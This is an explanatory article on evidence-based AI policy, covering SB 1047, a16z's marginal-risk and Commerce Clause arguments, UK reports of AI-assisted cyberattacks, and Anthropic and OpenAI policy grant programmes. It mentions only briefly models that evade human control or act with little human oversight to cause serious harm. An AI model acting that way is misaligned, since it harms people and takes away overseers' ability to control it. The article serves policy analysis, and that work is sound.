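# Evidence for AI policy: what frontier labs and investors ask for, and what counts

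## What is evidence-based policy, and how did it become a demand in AI?

Evidence-based policy is policy that a government chooses, and later revises, using systematic evidence about a problem and the effects of possible remedies. The idea came from medicine and spread to schooling, welfare and development aid. Since 2024 it has also been a standing demand in debates over how to regulate artificial intelligence. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), ask for it, as do their investors. Legislators and academics, some of whom want more regulation and some less, ask for it too, though not everyone who does means the same thing by it.

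### From medicine to government

Doctors compared treatments long before anyone spoke of evidence-based medicine. The ship's surgeon James Lind tried several remedies for scurvy on 12 similarly sick sailors and found that oranges and lemons worked best. In a comparison like Lind's, the person running it decides who gets which treatment. If the stronger patients get the lemons, the lemons look more effective than they are. A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning treatments by chance. Given enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, a US health policy foundation, Austin Bradford Hill and colleagues at Britain's Medical Research Council ran the first such trial in medicine in 1946, to test streptomycin against tuberculosis. Within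 a few decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug makers to include trial results in their applications.

In an observational study, researchers compare people who did and did not get a treatment in ordinary life, without assigning it at random, and adjust for the differences they can see. This is cheaper and quicker than a randomised trial, and it can cover harms that no one could ethically inflict in one. But the results can be wrong if the groups differ in some way that nobody recorded. *COVID's hydroxychloroquine lesson applies to social policy too* (Straight Talk on Evidence, 2020) describes an example. Policymakers promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on less rigorous studies. Randomised trials then found no benefit, and the FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorisation in June 2020.

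The modern movement owes a good deal to Archie Cochrane, who argued in a book of the early 1970s that health care should rest on treatments that research had shown to work. *Exploring the impact of providing evidence-based medicine training to service users* recounts how a group at McMaster University in Canada, including David Sackett, developed the idea into a working method in the 1980s. Sackett defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. In a 1992 statement quoted in *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine*, his working group held that "intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale" (reasoning from how a disease works to what ought to cure it) were insufficient on their own. The 1996 *BMJ* editorial *Evidence based medicine* still describes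 the practice as combining clinical expertise with the best external evidence.

Governments adopted the idea later. *A Brief History of Evidence-Based Policy* (Baron, 2018) defines it narrowly, as using rigorous methods, particularly randomised trials, to find out "what works" and then funding it. Baron reports that social policy had only a few such trials before 1980, and that the number in the US then grew rapidly. The US Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which President Trump signed in 2019, requires federal agencies to plan how they will build evidence, share non-sensitive data and appoint an officer in charge of evaluation. A 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", directs agencies to base their decisions on reproducible and transparent science. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Trump administration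 had withdrawn a Biden memorandum that also told agencies to follow the best available science. Two administrations with sharply different views of regulation have endorsed the same principle, so agreeing on it does little to settle how to regulate.

### How strong the evidence must be, and who has to bring it

The standard of evidence is how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone acts on it. Courts vary it with the stakes. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. A drug maker carries this burden before the FDA, so without convincing trials the drug stays off the market. A software company can usually release its product without meeting such a burden, and the people who want restrictions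 have to make the case for them.

Much of the dispute over evidence in AI is about who should bear the burden of proof. This matters mainly when evidence is thin, because the side with the burden then tends to lose. In 2024, the evidence about the most serious AI risks was very thin.

Fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies mainly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani draws this contrast in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). A central bank cannot randomly assign interest rates to countries, so it uses models and past data and expects to be wrong fairly often. AI policy has no settled standard. By the health standard there is almost no evidence for rules on catastrophic risk, but by the economic standard there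 may be enough to act on, so people can disagree about such rules while sincerely claiming to follow the evidence.

### The fight over SB 1047

The phrase "evidence-based policy" took hold in AI during 2024, in a dispute about a California bill. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some modified versions of them. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers, before training began, to secure the model against unauthorised access, have the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue.

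The central prohibition was on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did things that would be serious crimes if a person did them;
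- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. So it already contained a rough test of marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing technology makes possible.

Google, Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, Roll Call reported in *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The trade association NetChoice and its co-signers objected in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The members of Congress made evidence the issue. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination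 and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August the eight Democrats told Governor Gavin Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the State Assembly that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law".

These letters make one complaint about the problem, that nobody had seen a model cause a catastrophe, and another about the remedy, that nobody had standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause one. The second complaint seems fair against a law that bases liability on testing, but it also weakens the first. If the tests were as immature as Lofgren believed, a lack of alarming results was weak evidence about whether the danger existed. The letter of 7 August cites only one paper, on the societal impact of openly available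 models, for its claim that evidence of mass casualties was scarce.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short article dated 24 September 2024, presented its view as a "third approach" between strong regulation aimed at extreme risks and no regulation at all. Its 17 authors, most of them university computer scientists, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". By this rule, the more a policy commits a government to, the stronger the evidence it needs. They also thought that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

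The rule is sensible but vague. The article does not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. On the limited evidence of 2024, Bommasani and colleagues favoured transparency requirements, were open to a registry of capable models, and wanted reporting of harms after release, so they evidently did not consider disclosure highly committal. Some of SB 1047's provisions committed the state to rather little, such as requiring publication of a safety protocol, and others to a lot, such as forbidding the release of a model. The rule could therefore count in favour of half the bill and against the other half. Bommasani and colleagues also saw no solid evidence behind the computing-power thresholds that American and European rules of the time used to decide which models to cover, and SB 1047 relied on a threshold of the same type.

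They also suggested that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise might still agree on what to do if it does.

### The veto and what came after it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wrote that California might well act alone, provided that it acted on "empirical evidence and science".

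Newsom objected specifically to the bill's scope. He argued that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The latter claim may be right, but it is a conjecture about the future, like those behind the bill, and Newsom offered no data for it. He also didn't say what finding would have been enough for him to sign.

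Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence was "patently absurd". He cited mostly expert opinion: leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, and 73% of AI researchers in a survey expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Sackett's group would have called this insufficient on its own. But while a doctor who distrusts expert opinion can wait for a trial, there is no acceptable way to run a trial of a catastrophe. The newsletter Transformer made this point in a commentary on the sudden popularity of the phrase "evidence-based", arguing that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of such disasters "happening in the wild".

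On the day of the veto, Newsom also asked three academics to help produce the analysis he had found missing. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had signed the *Path* article five days earlier; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) described the task as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their capabilities and risks. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the announcement (California Governor's Office, 2025), the three academics urged that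 AI policy keep "emphasizing thoughtful scientific review".

By then the academic position had also changed. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, published a paper on evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. They still held that scientific understanding should inform policy, but they mainly argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release. The paper does not include the 2024 rule about highly committal policy. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the aim was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence", and added that people in other fields had used the desire for evidence to stymie governance.

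### Three things a call for evidence can mean

Some people who call for evidence oppose new rules until someone shows harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects several such statements, including one by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado argued for departing from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule and leaves regulation unchanged until the evidence exists. Transformer suspected that some who made this argument simply wanted to forestall regulation.

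Other people are asking for policy proposals backed by data. Newsom did this when he commissioned his expert group, and Bommasani and colleagues did it when they asked for a blueprint. Some frontier labs also invite outsiders to submit policy ideas, and sometimes pay for the work. These requests could lead to strict rules or to none, depending largely on who picks the questions and judges the answers.

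Labs and investors can also be asked for evidence to support their own positions. After the veto, Marc Andreessen, Casado's colleague and the firm's co-founder, thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth", according to Roll Call. The claim that SB 1047 would have slowed California's economic growth is an empirical forecast. House Science Committee Democrats at least offered an example to support a similar worry. Lofgren mentioned in her letter that Meta had held back an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. One company's decision under a different law is weak evidence, about as weak as much of what the bill's sponsors had. Labs that propose rules need evidence too. A lab that wants the law to require safety tests, for instance, needs to show that the tests can find the danger they are meant to find.

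## What do AI investors ask for, and does their own case meet the standard?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a good test case because its partners and policy staff have set out their position at length since 2024. The firm invests in AI startups, which it calls "Little Tech", so it stands to gain if the rules on them stay light. Martin Casado of a16z acknowledged his bias at a conference in December 2024, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on.

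Not everyone with money in AI agrees with the firm. Brice describes many venture capitalists speaking out against SB 1047, but Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, supported the bill.

### Casado's argument

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that the rules governments have developed for computer systems over decades already apply to AI, because AI systems are computer systems. In his view, some of those rules worked, such as extending lawful wiretaps to computer networks, but others failed every time, such as attempts to "regulate math" or put back doors into encryption. He therefore asks governments to understand AI's marginal risk before they make a new kind of rule. He says they lack that understanding because the discussion is still "very much based on research questions and hypotheticals".

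A month later, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, elaborated on the first step in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He compared a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers, and fraud committed with AI is likewise still fraud.

This is right, but existing criminal law mostly acts after the harm. It works well when the police can find the offender and the victim can recover, but badly against an anonymous attacker in another country or harm too large for anyone to compensate. Whether that gap justifies new rules for developers depends mostly on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the danger.

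### What the marginal-risk framework compares

Casado credits the idea to academics. Its fullest statement is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which covers open models, general-purpose AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search. For example, a model adds little risk by explaining something about a pathogen that Wikipedia also explains.

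The baseline makes a large difference. Comparing an open model with web search estimates what AI adds. Comparing it with a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, estimates what publishing the weights adds. The same model could add a lot by the first comparison and almost nothing by the second, for example if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get around.

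Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims a risk to go through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
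6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that the risk has gone up.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for software that searches automatically for security holes, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could adapt open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop or phone, and there had already been "clear, demonstrated harm".

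So Casado had good grounds in 2024 for calling much of the evidence thin, but not for calling the whole discussion hypothetical, since the paper with the imagery finding had been out for ten months when he wrote.

Casado had also changed the definition of marginal risk to "a new class of risk" that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". Kapoor and colleagues ask how much *more* harm there is, whether or not it is of a new class. If a new tool doubled the number of burglaries, but the burglars still came in through unlocked windows, the tool would clearly carry marginal risk by their definition but probably not by Casado's.

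Kapoor and colleagues list the framework's limits. It has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't handle dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes one of the harms in SB 1047, serious damage by a model acting with little human oversight.

### Who has to do the research?

Casado calls for "real, thorough research on marginal risk" but does not say who should do it or pay for it. This matters because the companies hold much of the relevant data. The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, but nobody sees all the uses of an open model because people can run it on their own machines.

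a16z gave a partial answer in a later plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It would have a federal office test models for national security capabilities, including the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and to evade human control. That is a substantial offer and goes well beyond waiting for evidence. But the plan's transparency rule would require developers to disclose only a model's builder, release date, intended uses, supported languages and licence terms, and the period its training data covers. A researcher could not estimate marginal risk from this information, which leaves out safety test results and records of misuse.

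Most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which was published more than two years after the six steps. If no one has to make that comparison, Casado's condition for new rules can stay unmet indefinitely, however large the risk is.

### Small additions and a moving baseline

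Evaluators who compare each model with the best one already available can also miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new model adds 5% to some type of harm. Each increase looks negligible, but after 20 releases the harm is about 2.7 times what it was (1.05^20). An evaluator who always uses the latest model as the baseline would never find a large marginal risk, while one who uses a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022, would find it easily. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other reference points, so the problem is more in how people might apply the framework than in the framework itself.

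*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter checks for open models that are well below the closed frontier. This seems sensible for any single release, but the frontier keeps moving. The paper also warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

Harm could also build up from ordinary use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes how conversations that are each acceptable could contribute to severe harm through repetition and feedback, particularly across a large population. It proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. If such harm exists, a test that examines one output at a time would miss it.

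### Do Casado's examples still hold?

Casado supports his argument with two fears that, he says, never came true. The older one is that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, was too dangerous to release, as many people said at the time. Casado replied that far more powerful models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". That still looks right about GPT-2, but it is no longer true of its successors, at least for cyberattacks, as the next part of this section explains.

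The other fear was that deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes of real people, would skew the 2024 US presidential election. Casado wrote that there had not been "a single meaningful example" of this. He cites no study, and the effect would be hard to detect, since ballots are secret and voters see thousands of messages from other sources. He may well be right, but a careful study that found no effect would be stronger evidence than the fact that nobody has noticed one.

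### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The finding comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three of its staff, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, which lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Both sides of the debate can quote the post, as the coverage by Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, shows. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it also said that the tools work faster than human attackers, search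 exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, and it called the result "an uplift in capability".

This is almost certainly marginal risk under Kapoor and colleagues' definition if the baseline is the technology that attackers had before. Cheaper attempts mean more attempts, and some targets will always be vulnerable. This is less clear if the baseline is closed models. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models, but also closed ones through illegal resellers, so it's hard to say how much the open weights added. Under Casado's definition there is probably no marginal risk, because the weaknesses are old and existing defences still work.

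Casado's definition seems too strict for deciding whether there is a problem. He gives the internet worm as an example of a risk that did justify new policy, but malicious programs had already spread by floppy disk, so the difference was partly speed and scale. His question is more useful for choosing a remedy. If ordinary security practice stops nearly all of these attacks, making organisations adopt it may be better than restricting models.

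The finding has weaknesses as evidence. It gives no number for the "marked rise", and some of the rise could come from attackers switching tools without doing more damage overall. The NCSC also noted that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that this may change.

It still bears on two earlier judgements. In its roadmap, a16z claimed that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But the two sides may not benefit equally, and the firm gave no data. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a co-author of the November post, argued in September 2026 that attackers could for now use AI more freely than defenders. Kapoor and colleagues gave automated vulnerability detection a low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better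 access to the best tools and that the balance wouldn't shift dramatically. They stated this assumption openly, as their sixth step requires, so a reader can see which part of the 2024 assessment now needs redoing.

On 3 November experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These may not be quite the same measure, but the evidence seems to have arrived about two months after the harm began. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

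### The "Evidence Gap" proposal

By 2026 the firm's attention had moved to the states and to the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine in American constitutional law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. One part of the doctrine is the Pike test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. A judge weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits within the state, and strikes the law down if the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

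The word "clearly" favours the state. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although four dissenting justices pointed to a price increase of 9.2%. The Court noted that farmers could convert all or some of their operations, or stop selling in California. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, respond that AI developers lack these options. No one can keep a freely downloadable model out of a single state. The argument is strong for open models but weaker for a company that runs its model on its own servers and knows where its paying customers are.

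The trouble with the Pike test, as Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap*, is that judges have almost nothing to weigh. (Jai Ramaswamy is a16z's chief legal and policy officer.) A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, they write, and no one knows whether $3 or $4 would sink it. Their essay appeared a week after Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over its AI Act, partly on these grounds. They propose that every state AI law come with a standard statement under three headings:

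- **Burdens:** compliance costs, disruption, and effects on prices and product quality, with ranges and assumptions.
- **Benefits:** the harm the law addresses, how common it is now, how much the law should reduce it, and how uncertain this is.
- **Alternatives:** the less burdensome options that lawmakers considered, and why they rejected them.

A government office would then check every six to twelve months whether the predictions had come true. Ramaswamy and Perault also want public funding for research on costs and benefits, and small-scale trials of rules.

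This proposal is better than Casado's because it doesn't demand proof before anyone acts. A legislature could write that the benefits are very uncertain and still pass the law. Ramaswamy and Perault say that the statement should not become a barrier to legislating, and that a good record could help a sound law survive in court. Such a statement would have made SB 1047 easier for both its supporters and its critics to judge.

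How fair it would be in practice depends on the type of harm. Legislators can estimate how common AI-assisted fraud is, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the benefits of a law to prevent one would look like guesswork next to compliance costs in dollars. The cost figures could also be skewed, because Ramaswamy and Perault would collect them partly through voluntary reports, including anonymous ones, and the companies with the highest costs or the strongest objections have the most reason to submit one.

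### The patchwork claim under the same headings

The firm makes its own empirical claim that a patchwork of differing state laws harms startups, and argues that Congress should therefore set the rules for developing models. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, wrote that such patchworks "have the power to cripple Little Tech". This is plausible, because a large company has hundreds of lawyers, while a startup may have none and would need to pull engineers off its product to work on compliance. But Perault gives no figure for the cost.

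Much of the case under the first heading, burdens, consists of counting bills. Ramaswamy and Perault report more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 by March 2026. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* follows a similar count with a warning about "burdensome compliance costs". But most bills never pass, and a bill that never passes imposes no compliance costs. According to AllMind's summary, Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), which makes the same case as a16z, counted more than 1,200 bills in 2025 and at least 145 laws, or about one in eight. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill modelled on Colorado's and that a similar bill in Connecticut failed. The laws that do pass vary enormously in what they require. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork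 grows in 2026* describes a Washington law that makes companion chatbots identify themselves as non-human, and another state's law that only commissions a study.

Some cost figures exist, but most don't measure the cost of a patchwork of laws. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that small companies' profits fell by 12%, against less than 5% for large ones. This is the best evidence on a16z's side, because it looks at what happened after a law took effect. It supports the claim that regulation can hit small firms harder, but not the claim about patchworks, since a single law covered the whole of Europe. If anything, it suggests that one national AI law could do the same damage.

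The largest estimates come from the US Chamber of Commerce, which calculates that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by reducing investment by small businesses (reported in Crenshaw and Richards 2025). If the law also reduced productivity by 1%, the loss could be nearly eight times as large, at 713,000 jobs by 2030. But the 1% comes from another group's projection for Colorado, made before the law had taken effect. A more basic problem is that the model gives every state the same law, so it doesn't estimate the cost of a patchwork of different state laws. It estimates the cost of one strict rule, which would presumably be much the same if Congress had written it. The Chamber's survey is more relevant because it covers conflicting state laws, and 65% of small businesses were worried about their costs, but it measures expectations rather than actual costs.

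California's official estimates are more detailed. Economists working for the state estimated that its rule on automated decisions would take a business 240 to 360 hours of programming in the first year, or roughly $22,000 to $33,000, and 15% to 30% of that in later years. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) suspects that official figures like these are too low, and checks them by asking three chatbots to play the part of a compliance officer. For a related rule on risk assessments, the state estimated 120 hours, while two of the chatbots gave 400 to 580 and the third gave 90 to 250. The experiment is interesting, but it produced chatbots' guesses rather than data about companies.

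Rinehart's ten-year totals seem to be about ten times too high. He puts the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the official figures he quotes, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $0.8 billion. He does acknowledge that such estimates are unreliable. He calls all of them "heroic" and cites a federal review of 200 official paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

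Trade groups often cite an EU-funded study's figure of 17% for what compliance adds to the cost of building a regulated AI system. ACT | The App Association (2025) uses it in a passage that calls the costs of state laws "difficult-to-estimate", and a representative of the group conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". The Fortune piece describes one company, PerceptIn, that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and spent over $344,000 per deployment. This is a single case, and the figure doesn't separate the cost of differing rules from the cost of having rules at all.

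Measuring the effect of the patchwork itself would require comparing what similar startups spend under one set of rules and under several, or tracking whether they leave states, delay products or close. None of these studies does either. The burden on startups may still be real and heavy, but on the evidence so far, its size is about as uncertain as many of the AI risks that a16z wants others to prove.

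a16z offers even less evidence of benefits. To show that its remedy would help, it would have to estimate how many more startups would survive under a single federal standard and weigh that against the protection people would lose without the state laws. Perault and Ramaswamy treat that loss as close to zero because it is "not clear" that procedural rules such as safety protocols and audits make anyone safer. That is a fair challenge to the states, but if no one has measured the effect, a16z can't assume it is zero.

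The firm has considered several alternatives, including federal rules on development with state rules on use. It says less about options that would keep state laws but make them cheaper to comply with, such as exempting small companies or having states copy one another's text. Both already happen to some extent. California's SB 53 requires only large developers to publish safety frameworks, a16z's own transparency proposal exempts less powerful models, and several states have drafted bills similar to Colorado's.

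Perault also raised the option of temporarily banning state AI regulation while researchers gathered data on the costs and benefits of both AI and its regulation. Such a ban would remove most of the new laws the researchers were supposed to study, though it might well give startups some relief.

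## What do frontier labs look for when they invite policy proposals?

Frontier labs also pay outsiders to develop and test policy ideas, and nearly all of their open calls concern AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic issued one in June 2025. OpenAI issued two in 2026, and Anthropic then replaced its small grants with a $200 million fund. Like most research funders, both companies want data, a sound method and a feasible plan. The calls differ more in how much they pay, how much company data researchers may use and who controls publication.

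### Anthropic's 2025 call

The programme opened on 27 June 2025, during an argument about evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered that "we've seen no evidence of this" and hoped that Amodei, as a scientist, would take "an evidence-based approach". *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the exchange that day. Lightcap had a point, since a forecast is not evidence, but the fact that OpenAI's customers weren't replacing junior staff in mid-2025 was only weak evidence about what would happen by 2030.

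Anthropic (2025) offered three ways to take part, including research grants and partnerships. Researchers could apply at any time for $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of credits for using its Claude models, to do original empirical research on subjects such as employment and productivity. Recipients had to share their findings within six months. Anthropic encouraged academic economists, data scientists and PhD students to apply, and offered help with its Economic Index, a public dataset on how people use Claude. Albergotti reported a plan for 20 to 50 grants, which would have totalled at most $2.5 million, excluding credits. Independent research institutions could also propose partnerships, for which Anthropic offered credits and other resources.

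The third route was a policy brief of two or three pages, which could win its author a place at a symposium, with travel and a fee. Anthropic wanted "concrete policy recommendations based on empirical evidence" that a government or organisation could adopt within 18 months, with a clear path to implementation. Briefs for the Washington event were due on 25 July, four weeks after the launch, and those for London on 12 September. Nobody can do much new research in four weeks, so Anthropic was in effect asking Washington applicants for ideas they already had.

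### What the symposium produced

In October 2025 the company published a selection, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which drew on symposium papers, its own Economic Advisory Council and other researchers. It sorted the ideas into nine groups by how badly AI might disrupt work:

- **Almost any scenario:** subsidies for on-the-job training, tax rules that favour retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines.
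- **Moderate job losses:** aid for displaced workers, starting at about $700 million a year, and taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that a model produces.
- **Rapid job losses:** public investment funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and a low-rate tax on business wealth.

Matching policies to scenarios is close to the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues asked for in 2024. But Anthropic gave no figure, such as an unemployment rate, that a government could use to tell when it had moved from one scenario to the next.

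The published selection contains less evidence than the call suggests. Some of the ideas have been tried elsewhere. For example, 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a national value-added tax, and the aid for displaced workers copies an American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. But Anthropic's summary contains no estimate of how any of the nine ideas would affect employment or wages. The 18-month test also seems to have been applied loosely. Congress could change the tax treatment of training in that time, but a US national value-added tax would probably take far longer.

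Anthropic said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions, though it had "consistently advocated" faster permitting and would benefit from it. But it also said that taxes on tokens and computing deserved serious study even though they would cut its profits. Members of its advisory council appear as authors or supporters under four of the nine headings, so the list draws on people already connected to the company as well as on the open call.

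The London School of Economics hosted the second symposium on 5 November. According to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025), speakers presented proposals from the open call and other research, and roundtables then covered labour policy, taxes and the government's ability to measure AI's effects. By then Anthropic had committed $10 million to expanding the programme.

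### OpenAI's two calls

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own policy proposals in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* and invited others to "build on, refine, challenge, or choose among" them. The paper came with an offer of research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

The application form, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), was open from 12 May to 28 June, and each organisation could apply once. Applicants had to name the OpenAI proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", explain why their method suited the question, cite earlier work that used a similar method, and supply a timetable and a simple budget. OpenAI accepted legal analysis and historical case studies as well as statistical work. Its requirements were less strict than Anthropic's on the type of evidence but clearer on method, because applicants had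 to justify their choice.

OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winners in August, who share up to $1 million in credits and $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 in cash per project. OpenAI said more than 400 people and organisations responded, but it had already reported more than 400 responses by email on 9 June, before the form closed, so this may not be the number of full applications. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) noted that the American winners come from across the political spectrum. They include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which will work with the liberal Urban Institute, and the Progressive Policy Institute.

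The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. Most will produce reports, frameworks or working groups, but a few will run tests. A hospital in São Paulo will run a controlled evaluation of an AI system for organising patient records before any clinical use. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will build AI agents that simulate how households respond to government payments, then compare the predictions with how households responded to earlier policies. If the predictions don't match, governments will know not to rely on the simulation. The American Enterprise Institute's project will extend Anthropic's scenarios by linking measurable signs of disruption to specific policy responses.

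OpenAI's other call, the Economic Research Exchange, is for academic-style research. OpenAI (2026) issued it on 8 June with a deadline of 5 July and promised decisions by 31 July. Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $115,000 over a full year. The main attraction is probably access to records of how people use OpenAI's products. Selected researchers can use these under a non-disclosure agreement, but OpenAI will never share the conversations themselves.

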